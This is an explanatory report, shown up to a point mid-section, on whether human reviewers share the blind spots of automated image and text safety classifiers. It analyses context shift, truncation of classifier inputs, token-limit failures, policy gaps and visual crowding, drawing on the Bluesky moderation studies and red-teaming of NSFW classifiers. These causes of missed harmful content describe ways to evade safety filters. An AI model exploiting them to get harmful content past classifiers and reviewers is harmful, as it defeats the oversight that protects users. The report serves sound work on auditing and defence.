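# Whether human reviewers share the context-shift blind spots of automated safety classifiers

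## What a second, human check can and cannot add

A safety classifier is a program, often an AI model, that labels content as allowed or harmful. Social networks run classifiers on the pictures and messages that users post, and companies that offer image generators run them on the output. A classifier can label harmful content as allowed (a miss) or harmless content as harmful (a false alarm). Many operators therefore add human review, in which people look at some of the items and can overrule the program.

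Human review helps with a classifier's misses only if reviewers catch them, and context shift makes that doubtful. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for a change in the harmless surroundings of harmful content that alters the classifier's verdict while the harm stays the same. For example, most classifiers block a picture of a nude person in an empty scene but may pass one that shows the same person in a group of dressed people. A human reviewer might spot the nude figure at once, or might also miss it in the crowd.

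### Where people enter the pipeline

Usually, the classifier first scores each item and uses a cut-off to either flag it as harmful or pass it. People then review some of the flagged items, some of the passed items, or some of both. A reviewer who sees only flagged items can correct false alarms but cannot catch misses, because every miss is among the passed items.

The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation log, so outsiders can study such a pipeline. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10.6 million labels that the network attached to posts in 2025. Pornography labels arrived a median of 5.5 seconds after the post, which suggests that a program applied them. Rudeness labels took a median of 8.4 days, which suggests that people did, and the company's transparency report supports this. For the automated labels, Bluesky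 sends each image to Hive, a commercial classifier that returns scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred visual categories. Fixed rules turn these scores into labels, so that a self-harm score of 0.96 or more, for example, triggers the self-harm label. Human moderators mostly work on posts that users have reported.

The researchers also judged 1,000 random posts by hand. They found 27 harmful ones, of which the service had labelled six. Ten of the 27, including all six labelled posts, were of the kinds that Bluesky leaves to the classifier. The other 17 were of kinds that it leaves mainly to moderators, such as insults and threats. These are small numbers, and moderators cannot read every post and probably never opened most of the 17, so those posts should not be counted as human misses. To search where misses were likely, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models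 Moderate Online Content?*, took the 1,000 unlabelled posts that most resembled posts Bluesky had labelled, and judged 34.6% of them harmful.

Neither study measures how often people miss the same harmful posts as the classifier. Both treat human annotators' labels as correct, so a harmful post that the annotators overlooked counts as harmless. An audit designed this way cannot detect harmful posts that both the classifier and the annotators missed.

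The same problem can go unnoticed in planning models. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a simulated classifier ranks tweets, and moderators review as many of the top-ranked ones as they have time for. The simulation assumes that moderators deal successfully with every hateful tweet they review, so its estimate of how much hate a given workforce could stop is an upper limit.

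### What the law expects of human review

Legislators also rely on people to catch machines' errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which is undue reliance on a machine's verdict, including when it flags nothing. Organisations that deploy such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

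These duties do not apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from their original date of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk fields. The more relevant law for platforms is the Digital Services Act, which requires them to disclose how far they use automated tools and human oversight.

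The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not in itself produce better outcomes.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a classifier misses 30% of harmful items and a human reviewer misses 20%. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both will miss 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of harmful items. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses these figures for people and AI assistants looking for laboratory hazards to argue that even a mediocre second checker is worth having.

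The same two miss rates are compatible with quite different results. If everything the reviewer misses is also something the classifier misses, 20% of the harm gets past both. If no item defeats both, none does. The number that decides the matter is the conditional miss rate, the share of the classifier's misses that a human reviewer also misses when they come up for review:

shared misses = classifier's miss rate × conditional miss rate

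Under independence the conditional miss rate is simply the reviewer's ordinary miss rate, here 20%. In the worst case it is 67%.

The formula holds only if the reviewer sees everything the classifier misses. If only a tenth of those misses reach a reviewer, the pair lets through 27.6% of the harm even if their errors are independent, which is barely better than the classifier alone. A low conditional miss rate therefore helps little when reviewers don't see the content the classifier passes.

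Independence between the classifier's errors and the reviewers' errors is a strong assumption, and it can fail even if the two never communicate. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmful photographs, 900 are plain and 100 are crowded. The classifier misses 5% of the plain ones and 60% of the crowded ones, 105 in all. Reviewers miss 5% of the plain ones and 50% of the crowded ones, 95 in all. Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts about 10 shared misses. Calculating each kind separately, and assuming independence within each kind, gives about 32. Reviewers would then miss 31% of the photographs the classifier missed, rather than 9.5%, simply because both find crowded photographs harder.

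Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed how human and software errors combine in breast-cancer screening, where software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a specialist reader decides whether to recall the patient. When the two examine the films separately, the rate at which both fail equals the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive if the cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier. Software that was good at detecting the cancers people overlook would therefore be useful even if it did much worse on the rest.

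They also modelled a reader who sees the software's marks while deciding, with figures that they chose for illustration:

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses, after a miss by the software | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses, after a correct mark | 14% | 40% |

The reader in this example misses 19% of cancers overall but 46% of those the software missed. If difficult cases make up 20% of cancers instead of 10%, with every other figure in the table unchanged, the second rate rises to 61%. That rate therefore depends on the mix of items as well as the reviewer, and a figure from a test set of deliberately hard pictures may not hold for ordinary traffic.

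In this example, improving the software on difficult cancers helps more than improving it on easy ones, even though difficult ones are rarer. Making the software ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer lowers the reader's overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers do nearly as well on easy cases without a correct mark from the software. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%.

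However, the 90% conditional miss rate in the table could mean that readers relax when the software marks nothing, or equally that the "difficult" class mixes cases that both reader and software tend to miss with cases that neither does. Strigini and colleagues point out that only a finer analysis of the data can tell these explanations apart. The remedies differ, since hiding the software's output might help with complacent readers but would not make a cancer easier to see.

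### Sensitivity and criterion

Miss rates alone have another weakness, which signal detection theory was designed to address. The theory treats each decision as a noisy measurement. Every item gives the observer, human or machine, some evidence of harm. Harmful items give more on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell curves of evidence for harmful and harmless items overlap. The observer reports harm whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Harmful items below the cut-off are misses, and harmless items above it are false alarms.

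Two quantities describe the observer, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) set out in *Beyond detection rate*. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in units of their spread (the standard deviation). It measures how well the observer can tell harmful from harmless items, whatever the observer's readiness to report harm. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off, or how much evidence the observer demands before reporting harm. Both can be worked out from the hit rate (the share of harmful items the observer reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items the observer reports). The neuroscience study *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives the usual formulas:

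d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 whose cut-off lies midway between the curves has a c of 0. Out of 100 harmful and 100 harmless pictures, this reviewer misses 16 and raises 16 false alarms. If the reviewer starts to require stronger evidence before flagging a picture, and so moves the cut-off up by one unit, misses rise to 50 and false alarms fall to 2. The reviewer still tells harmful pictures from harmless ones equally well, so d′ remains 2 (0 minus −2), but the stricter cut-off raises c to 1.

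Suppose instead that the pictures become harder to judge, so that d′ falls to 1 while the cut-off stays midway. Misses and false alarms both rise to 31. Readers cannot tell from misses alone whether the reviewer is stricter or the task is harder, so studies of shared misses need to report false alarms as well.

Classifiers also have a criterion, which is the score an image must reach before a rule acts on it. Singh and colleagues examined 36 harmful images that Bluesky's automated rules had let through. In 22 of them, Hive's score for a relevant category was at least 0.55 but below the threshold, which is as high as 0.98 for some categories. The classifier had therefore picked up some sign of harm in these images. A reviewer with a lower criterion could catch such images without being any better at telling harmful from harmless, but would also raise more false alarms.

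### Three answers

Human reviewers could cover a classifier's gaps if people and programs fail for unrelated reasons. The argument is that people, unlike programs, tire and lose concentration over a shift, but they understand situations that a program has never met. If the failures are independent, the chance that both miss a case is the product of their miss rates. Radpour makes this case about fatigue and attention, with the AI system checking the human, but the calculation is the same when the human checks the AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also notes documented cases of operators catching automated systems' errors. However, Radpour assumes independence without measuring it, and the same paper calls correlated errors the most dangerous situation.

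Others expect people to repeat the misses, because an item may be hard for anyone when the harmful part is small, half hidden or ambiguous. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives this some support with its finding on content moderation dilemmas. However, its examples involve deciding which of two abusive posts more urgently needs manual review, which is a different task from finding one figure in a crowd. Finding the same items difficult also doesn't prove that people and models get the same ones wrong. Automation bias is a separate reason to expect repeated misses, since a reviewer who trusts the program when it flags nothing will miss the same items, even easy ones.

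Whether human reviewers share a classifier's blind spots may also depend on the cause of the miss and the conditions of review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about oversight in general: whether people catch an AI system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseers' ability, and on what they can do about an error once they find it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's job as signal detection, which allows both sensitivity and criterion to change with the circumstances.

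Bluesky's missed images show why the cause of a miss could matter so much. In the 14 that were not near misses, Hive gave high scores to categories such as "general suggestive", but Bluesky had written no rule for those categories. A missing rule doesn't hide an image's content from a human reviewer, but a crowd of clothed people around a nude figure might.

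## Sorting the classifier's misses by cause

To predict whether people will repeat a classifier's misses, an operator can sort known misses by cause, because each cause implies a different answer. The three causes that matter most here are that the harmful part of an item never reached the classifier, that the surrounding context changed the verdict, and that the classifier's definition of harm differs from that of the people who object to the item.

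### Collecting misses and checking the labels

An operator has to look for misses among the items that the classifier let through. Random sampling is unbiased but slow. Singh and colleagues judged 1,000 random posts and found only four harmful ones that Bluesky's classifier had let through, counting only the kinds of harm that Bluesky leaves to the classifier. At that rate, an operator would have to read about 50,000 posts to collect 200 misses.

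Searching for posts that resemble known harm, as Majumdar and colleagues did, finds misses faster but favours familiar kinds. Red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, produces many misses, but the kinds found depend on what the testers thought to try. The operator should record how each miss was found, because the share of misses that human reviewers also make depends on the mix of kinds collected.

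Some apparent misses are labelling errors. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for language models, reports that a substantial share of the classifier's apparent errors came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. The developers were judging their own classifier, so they may have been generous. Still, it makes sense to have a second person relabel each item, without knowing the classifier's verdict, before counting it as a miss.

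### Harmful content that never reached the classifier

A classifier cannot detect text it doesn't receive. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives an example from a study of whether a monitor could notice a change in the material that reaches a text classifier. One test set had 300 long texts, each with a harmful passage at the beginning, middle or end of a harmless wrapper. The texts were 2,152 to 6,098 characters long, but the program that loaded them kept only the first 1,000.

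The study's own loading program cut the whole harmful passage from all 200 texts that had it in the middle or at the end, so the classifiers scored only the harmless text around it. The program also cut part of the harmful passage from 18 of the other 100 texts. Because the fault was in the program, any classifier would have failed in the same way.

Such a fault is easy to overlook. Leong inspected 20 of the texts and found the harmful passage in the intended place every time, but reading the texts as written doesn't show what the classifier received. The results didn't look odd either, because the monitor raised its alarm after 25 to 47 texts on average, depending on the classifier, about as fast as on the other test sets. It was reacting to the wrapper, which differed from the ordinary prompts that came before.

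A person who reads the whole text has no special reason to share these misses. If a reviewer overlooks 10% of harmful passages in texts of this length, they would miss about 20 of the 200 texts whose harmful passage was cut off, a conditional miss rate of 10%. If the review screen also shows only the first 1,000 characters, the reviewer will miss all 200, however careful or skilled they are.

Review tools can easily make such cuts, for example by showing only a small preview of a picture, a single frame of a video, or a reply without the post it answers. Singh and colleagues report that replies make up 96% of the posts Bluesky labelled rude, but less than 10% of those it labelled pornographic. Hiding the original post would therefore have little effect on reviews of pornography but a large effect on reviews of rudeness, where the harm often depends on what the reply is about.

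A classifier can also receive the whole item and fail to return a verdict. This can happen when operators use a reasoning model, which produces hidden working before it answers, and limit how much text it may generate. When Leong set this limit at 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the reasoning models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. The software assigned each empty answer a default score. If that default counts as safe, harmful items pass without being judged.

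OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to score half of the harmless prompts, but about 117 to score half of a set of harmful prompts with attack text added. A limit between the two would leave harmful prompts unscored more often than harmless ones. The harmful prompts were also longer, so their length may explain the difference. Either way, the failure comes from a software setting, so we have no reason to expect it in human reviewers.

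To recognise these misses, the operator needs a copy of exactly what the classifier received and returned. The cause is clear if the harmful part is missing from the input or the classifier returned no valid verdict.

### Surroundings that change the verdict

In a context shift, the classifier still receives the harmful part of the input. Xie and colleagues found that image classifiers misjudged 4.1% to 36% of the nude and sexual images in a large synthetic set, depending on the classifier.

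Harmless text can also make harmful text harder to detect when nobody is trying to evade a filter. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small open language models numbered lists of sentences from tweets and Wikipedia comments, and asked which sentences were harmful. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, all three models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences. This held for toxic, offensive and hateful language.

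The models also found harmful sentences more reliably near the beginning of a list than near the end. Cutting off the text can produce a similar pattern. Moving the harmful passage through the text easily distinguishes the two causes, because detection collapses at a fixed point if the text was cut off but declines gradually if harmless text was added.

When the models judged sentences one at a time, they missed few toxic comments, and Llama 3 caught 98% of them. This suggests that reviewers can test for context shift by submitting the harmful part of a missed item alone. If the classifier now flags it, the surrounding content probably caused the miss.

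The test needs a control because a classifier may flag almost anything it sees alone. Llama 3's published figures imply that it also flagged about 30% of the harmless comments. An operator should therefore also submit harmless parts of the same items alone, and count the test as informative only if the classifier flags the harmful parts much more often. Cropping a figure from a picture and enlarging it changes its size as well as its surroundings. Keeping the figure at its original size on a plain background avoids this.

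It is less clear why longer lists led to more misses. The models may have become less sensitive, applied a stricter criterion, or both. They reported far too many sentences as harmful when they saw them one at a time, but in long lists the share they reported was close to the true share, which suggests that a stricter criterion explains at least part of the increase in misses.

The share of reported sentences that were harmful also fell as the lists grew, but this would happen even if sensitivity stayed the same, because harmful sentences made up less of each list. The false-alarm rate at each length would help show whether sensitivity fell or the criterion became stricter. The difference matters because lowering the cut-off would make up for a stricter criterion but not for lost sensitivity.

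Whether a human reviewer will share a classifier's miss is hardest to predict when the surrounding content caused it. Adding harmless sentences gives a reader more to get through, and nearby objects can stop a viewer from recognising a figure, an effect called crowding. Other changes to the surroundings may mislead a classifier but leave the harm just as easy for a person to see.

### Different definitions of harm

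A classifier with a narrow definition of harm appears to miss items that people with a wider definition report. Two people can likewise see the same things in a picture and disagree about whether it is harmful.

The default policy of ShieldGemma 2, Google's image classifier, forbids only explicit or graphic sexual acts, content that encourages dangerous activities such as building firearms, and shocking or gratuitous violence (*ShieldGemma 2*, 2025). It has no category for stereotypes or hate, although operators can write their own policies. Bluesky's "sexual" label is broader than Google's rule on sexual content. According to Majumdar and colleagues, it covers images that imply sexual intent through poses, context or partial nudity. A suggestive photograph of a person in underwear could therefore fall under Bluesky's label without violating Google's policy.

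As *KidsNanny* (2026) points out, the developers also did not design the classifier to detect harm that arises only when a harmless picture carries certain words. A reviewer who reads the words may well notice such harm.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared ShieldGemma 2's verdicts with the judgements of people whom safety research often leaves out. These were students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. The students typed prompts into a tool that returned 12 AI-generated images at a time. They then picked out harmful images and stated what kind of harm they saw. The resulting dataset, PLACES, holds 26,139 prompt-image pairs. With its default policy, ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of the images safe.

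Missing categories explain only part of this gap. The classifier also passed 49% of the images students labelled violent and 85% of those they labelled sexually explicit, even though its policy has categories for both. But the students may have understood "sexually explicit" more broadly. The example in their training workshops was a suggestive picture of a partly unclothed woman, which may not count as an explicit sexual act under Google's policy. The researchers did not separate images the policy allows from images the classifier misjudged, so 55.5% is not ShieldGemma 2's miss rate under its own rules.

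Agreement between the students and the classifier can be equally misleading. ShieldGemma 2 flagged half of the images that students had submitted as stereotypes. It has no category for stereotypes, so it must have rated them unsafe for some other reason.

Some of the students' objections concerned local norms. For example, they reported pictures of people entering an Indian temple in sandals and of the Indian flag used as a couch cover. A moderator from elsewhere could see the sandals and find nothing wrong. A written rule against such pictures would change that decision, but a larger image or more time would not. The disagreement is about policy, so it should not count as a failure to see.

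Statistics on shared misses can hide this difference. Suppose a town's residents consider 100 pictures harmful, but the operator's policy forbids only 60 of them. A classifier and a reviewer who both apply the policy without error will pass the same 40 pictures. Measured against the residents' judgements, each has a miss rate of 40%, and the conditional miss rate is 100%, although neither overlooked anything. If the reviewer applies the residents' definition instead, the conditional miss rate falls to zero.

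### When trained reviewers apply the same policy

Something similar may happen with real reviewers. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people in the United States and Britain rate 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with the prompts that produced them. They recruited equally from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and called the dataset DIVE. They compared these ratings with the verdicts of two classifiers, ShieldGemma 2 and LlavaGuard, and with the majority vote of five raters trained in safety policy.

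The trained raters and both classifiers all called an image safe in 68% of the cases in the bias category, which covers stereotypes and hate, compared with 38% for sexually explicit images and 35% for violent ones. Using the diverse group's most common rating as the standard, the trained raters and the classifiers all missed a large share of the harmful bias images. Training people in a conventional safety policy may therefore lead them to miss the same bias images that a classifier misses.

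These percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose images on which earlier judgements had differed. In 366 of the 1,000 cases, the person who submitted the image had called it unsafe and all five trained raters had called it safe. This sample makes the trained raters look lenient.

Members of the diverse group also did not share a single definition. Their agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In simulations with small panels, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that panels drawn from everyone else tended to pass. So the overlap between a classifier's misses and people's also depends on who reviews the items.

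*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 of the raters' comments, which show that many of these disagreements were not about what an image contained. One image clearly showed a secretary sitting on a table. Asked why it might be harmful, 19 raters chose "sexual", 18 chose "stereotype" and four said that it was not harmful.

### Changing the classifier's definition

An operator might try to remove such misses by writing its own policy into the classifier's instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this by giving altered definitions of safety to 13 language models that judge whether prompts are safe. Under one definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral mentions of sensitive subjects were unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages,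 the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5% on average.

The models seem to have understood the new definitions. They adapted more than twice as well when the researchers asked them to sort the same prompts into "A" and "B", using equivalent definitions that didn't mention safety. Most also had no trouble applying an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Their training had apparently given them a fixed idea of what counts as unsafe, which the written policy only partly overrode. A reviewer who follows the operator's policy would not share the resulting misses.

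A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still miss most violations. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested how four models from 2024 and 2025 applied separate rules on offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. On one set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 25% of the violations of the rule on intent, but was still 92% accurate because violations were rare. The models also often gave the same verdict under two rules that called for different ones. The percentages are approximate because the correct answers came from another model's scores, which the researchers checked against human judgements on a sample.

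Misses that look like a difference in definition can come from missing knowledge. Alloula and colleagues also wrote 194 English prompts that only someone who knew certain slang or events from after July 2025 could judge. A short explanation of the unfamiliar terms raised the models' average F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. A reviewer who doesn't know the slang may well miss the same prompts, and the same explanation could help.

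### Testing each miss

The operator starts with the easiest check, comparing the saved input with the original item. If the harmful part is missing, the search for a cause can stop there. If the input is complete, the operator submits the harmful part in plain surroundings, along with harmless controls. If the classifier still passes it, the operator compares the definitions in use and asks reviewers to point to what they object to. The operator needs to sample items deliberately for this last step, because a classifier can be highly confident that something outside its definition is harmless, and a queue of uncertain cases would omit such items.

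Some misses will fit none of the three causes. The classifier received the harmful part in plain surroundings and its policy forbids such content, but it still let the item through. The operator can't predict from these misses whether reviewers would catch the same items, so it has to show them the items and count how many they catch. Other misses have more than one cause, for example when a suggestive picture lies outside the classifier's policy and also shows a crowded scene. The operator should record both causes, since removing only one may not change the verdict.

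| Cause | How to recognise it | Should people share the miss? |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful part never reached the classifier | The saved input lacks the harmful part, and the classifier flags the item once it receives all of it | No, if they see the whole item; yes, if their screen makes the same cut |
| The surroundings changed the verdict | The input is complete, and the classifier flags the harmful part in plain surroundings but passes most harmless controls | Sometimes, depending on whether the surroundings also hide the harm from people |
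| The classifier and people define harm differently | People can point to the disputed feature, but the definitions in use differ on whether it is allowed | Yes, if they apply the classifier's definition; no, if they apply a wider one that covers the item |

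## Judging when clutter will defeat people too

If a classifier misses a harmful item because of its surroundings, people will repeat the miss only if the same surroundings hide the harm from them. Vision scientists know two ways a person can fail to see something in plain view. In crowding, nearby objects keep a person from recognising an object that is easy to recognise on its own. In inattentional blindness, a person doesn't notice an unexpected object because their attention is on another task. Looking straight at the object usually prevents crowding but often doesn't prevent inattentional blindness, so a review team needs a different remedy for each.

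### How crowding works

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, called the point of fixation. An object's eccentricity is its distance from that point, measured as an angle at the eye. On a screen 60 cm away, one degree covers about one centimetre.

Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, demonstrates crowding with a drawing. A single duck appears to the left of a cross, and the same duck appears to the right, at the same size and distance from the cross but among other ducks. A viewer who keeps looking at the cross can tell which way the left duck is facing but not the right one. Since size and distance are the same, the difference comes from the surrounding ducks, called flankers, and not from blurred vision away from fixation.

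Flankers make an object's features look jumbled and distorted, as Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2019) explain in *Beyond Bouma's window*, but they don't make the object disappear. The survey *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) likewise notes that crowding makes neighbouring objects hard to tell apart but does not affect their detection. A reviewer looking at one side of a group photograph would therefore see that people are standing on the other side, but might not be able to tell that one of them is undressed.

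How close a flanker must be to interfere depends mainly on eccentricity. The Dutch researcher Herman Bouma found this in 1970 with a letter between two others, and the rule now bears his name:

critical spacing ≈ b × eccentricity

The critical spacing is the smallest centre-to-centre distance between an object and its neighbours at which a viewer can still recognise the object. Textbooks usually put b, the ratio of this spacing to the object's distance from fixation, at 0.4 to 0.5. If an object is 10 degrees from fixation, its neighbours must be at least 4 to 5 degrees away, or roughly 4 to 5 cm on the screen. If the viewer's gaze moves to within 2 degrees of the object, a spacing of 1 degree is enough.

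*The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* (Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the careful laboratory surveys of crowding. Three letters or digits appeared for 150 milliseconds, and the observer had to name the middle one. For displays away from fixation, an eye tracker checked that the observer was looking at the central cross. The researchers measured 13 critical spacings twice for each observer, varying the eccentricity, the direction from fixation, the arrangement of the flankers and the typeface. A straight line relating spacing to eccentricity, with only a slope and a constant, explained 82% of the variance in the logarithms of the spacings. The constant is needed because some crowding remains even at fixation, though only between objects that are extremely close together.

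Their slope, b, was lower than the textbook value. After correcting for differences in method, they put b at 0.24 in their own data, 0.35 in Bouma's, and 0.30 on average across five modern studies. With a b of 0.30, the object 10 degrees from fixation needs a gap of only 3 degrees. Flankers in line with the point of fixation interfere from almost twice as far away as flankers to either side of that line.

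As a rough example, suppose a group photograph is 30 cm wide on the screen and shows people 1.5 cm apart in a single row. If b is 0.5, a figure's neighbours crowd it whenever the reviewer looks more than about 3 cm away from it. If b is 0.3, the limit is about 5 cm. Three to five well-placed glances would therefore cover the row. Crowding also weakens when the neighbours look different from the object, so a nude figure among people in dark suits should be easier to recognise out of the corner of the eye than one among sunbathers.

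### When more neighbours help

Extra flankers sometimes help, although Bouma's law suggests they can only do harm. In experiments that Doerig and colleagues describe, people judged whether one short line was slightly to the left or right of another. Drawing a square around the lines made this much harder, but adding more squares on both sides gradually made it easier again. This effect, called uncrowding, involved squares as far as 8.5 degrees from the lines, although the offset between the lines was less than a tenth of a degree.

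Grouping is a likely explanation. A single square seems to belong with the lines inside it, whereas a row of identical squares forms a separate pattern, so the lines stand out. Doerig and colleagues tested a range of models of human vision on 40 displays of this kind. Unlike people, models that only blended neighbouring features did worse with every added square. Adding a component that resembles grouping brought the models' results much closer to people's.

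An operator therefore can't predict how well reviewers will do just by counting the people in a picture. A nude figure might be easier to pick out of a uniformed choir than out of a small, mixed group, but this is a guess, because the experiments used lines and simple shapes. Spacing remains a useful guide, since Strasburger points out that a larger distance still means less crowding, all else being equal.

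### Clutter in early neural networks

Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits and then placed other characters beside the digits. Accuracy fell as the added characters moved closer and increased in number, much as it does in people.

For the standard networks, however, a flanked digit was as hard to recognise at the centre of the picture as at the side, because they apply the same filters everywhere. A person can escape crowding by looking directly at the object, but these networks had no equivalent of moving the eyes.

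Training on cluttered images helped only when the test images had the same clutter. Networks trained on digits with flankers 120 pixels away did well at that spacing. When the flankers were 240 pixels away, which ought to be easier, accuracy fell below the level for digits alone. Developers who add crowded pictures to a training set should also test the classifier on other arrangements.

Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi thought those networks were too small to be informative, so in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) they tested three larger ones on letters. Accuracy again tended to rise with spacing, but only slightly, and for some combinations of letters it fell. In people, the similarity of the letters matters much more than their size, which has little effect, but the networks showed neither pattern clearly. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues report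 in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (2021) that many networks also fail to reproduce uncrowding, although adding a stage that divides the picture into separate objects can correct this.

These results are from the networks of their time. They are a reason not to assume that a program and a person will fail on the same cluttered pictures, but an operator can't use them to predict how a classifier built on a current model will behave.

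### Why current models miss small things in busy pictures

Many newer classifiers are vision-language models, which take a picture and a written instruction. Recent tests of these models mostly vary an object's size or how much surrounds it, rather than the exact spacing of flankers. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on networks, includes crowding and uncrowding images that make a closer comparison with people possible.

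The size tests matter here because a person in a group photograph usually takes up less of the picture than a person photographed alone. Online services make the person smaller still by shrinking large pictures before the model receives them. In an example from *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels is only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's default setting rejects the photograph, which is another way for a classifier to return no verdict.

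Vohra and Xu also tested models on 601 questions about small details in large photographs. Sending each photograph as an overview plus up to nine enlarged tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 14.5 percentage points. When shrinking had destroyed the detail, both families answered about half the time that they couldn't tell, but Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of all these cases and Claude in 5% to 9%. A rule that sends only uncertain items to people would therefore catch fewer of Gemini's misses.

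Zooming in enlarges an object and removes its surroundings. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated the two effects in three open models. They collected questions that a model answered wrongly from the whole picture but correctly after a zoom, then changed one thing at a time. The table shows how many of these failures each change corrected when the model had first received a shrunken picture.

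| Change to the picture | Failures corrected | Same change applied to a random region |
|---|---|---|
| Blank out the background and keep the object at the same size | 23–38% | 9–15% |
| Add an enlarged copy of the object, made from the pixels the model had already received | 65–74% | 1–2% |

Blanking out the background, which resembles the plain-background test in the previous section, helped much less than enlargement. Most of these failures therefore had more to do with small size than with distracting surroundings, even though the model had enough detail to answer. A reviewer who sees the picture at a comfortable size has no obvious reason to make the same mistakes. But the questions were about colours, positions, counts and words, so the share of failures due to size may differ for nudity or violence.

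Surroundings can affect whether an object is found even when its size stays the same. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find symbols in architectural drawings. When they put eight pieces of a drawing into one request without shrinking the symbols, the share of symbols the model found fell from 77% to 47%. The drop may be due more to the amount of material the model had to search, which the next section covers, than to the closeness of neighbouring objects.

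The kind of clutter around an object matters as well as the amount. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that when a picture contained a shape similar to the one models were asked to find, they more often missed the target when it was present and more often reported it when it was absent. Since misses and false alarms rose together, the similar shapes must have reduced the models' sensitivity. Crowding in human vision also increases with similarity. But the researchers measured similarity inside the models, and two things with nearly the same representation in a model may look quite different to a person.

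Human reviewers are more likely to miss what a classifier misses when one object hides another. *Robust Grounding with MLLMs Against Occlusion and Small Objects* (2026) finds that recent models struggle to locate named objects in crowded scenes. If a bystander covers most of a nude figure, a reviewer can't reveal the covered part by looking longer or enlarging the image.

These limits also change from one model to the next. Shi and colleagues measured objects relative to the patches into which each model divides a picture, and found that Gemini 4 could reliably find objects less than half as wide as those its predecessor, Gemini 3.8, needed. An operator who changes models should repeat the tests, because the new model will catch some of what the old one missed, and its remaining misses may be of a different kind.

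### How the review screen restores crowding

In laboratory studies of crowding, people usually have to keep their eyes on a cross while the object appears too briefly for them to look at it. Reviewers have neither restriction, which makes a large difference. In a separate test of 100 people without an eye tracker, Kurzawski and colleagues measured an average slope of 0.12 instead of 0.20. They attribute the drop to "peeking", in which people look towards where they expect the letters to appear, and this is the right way for a reviewer to work.

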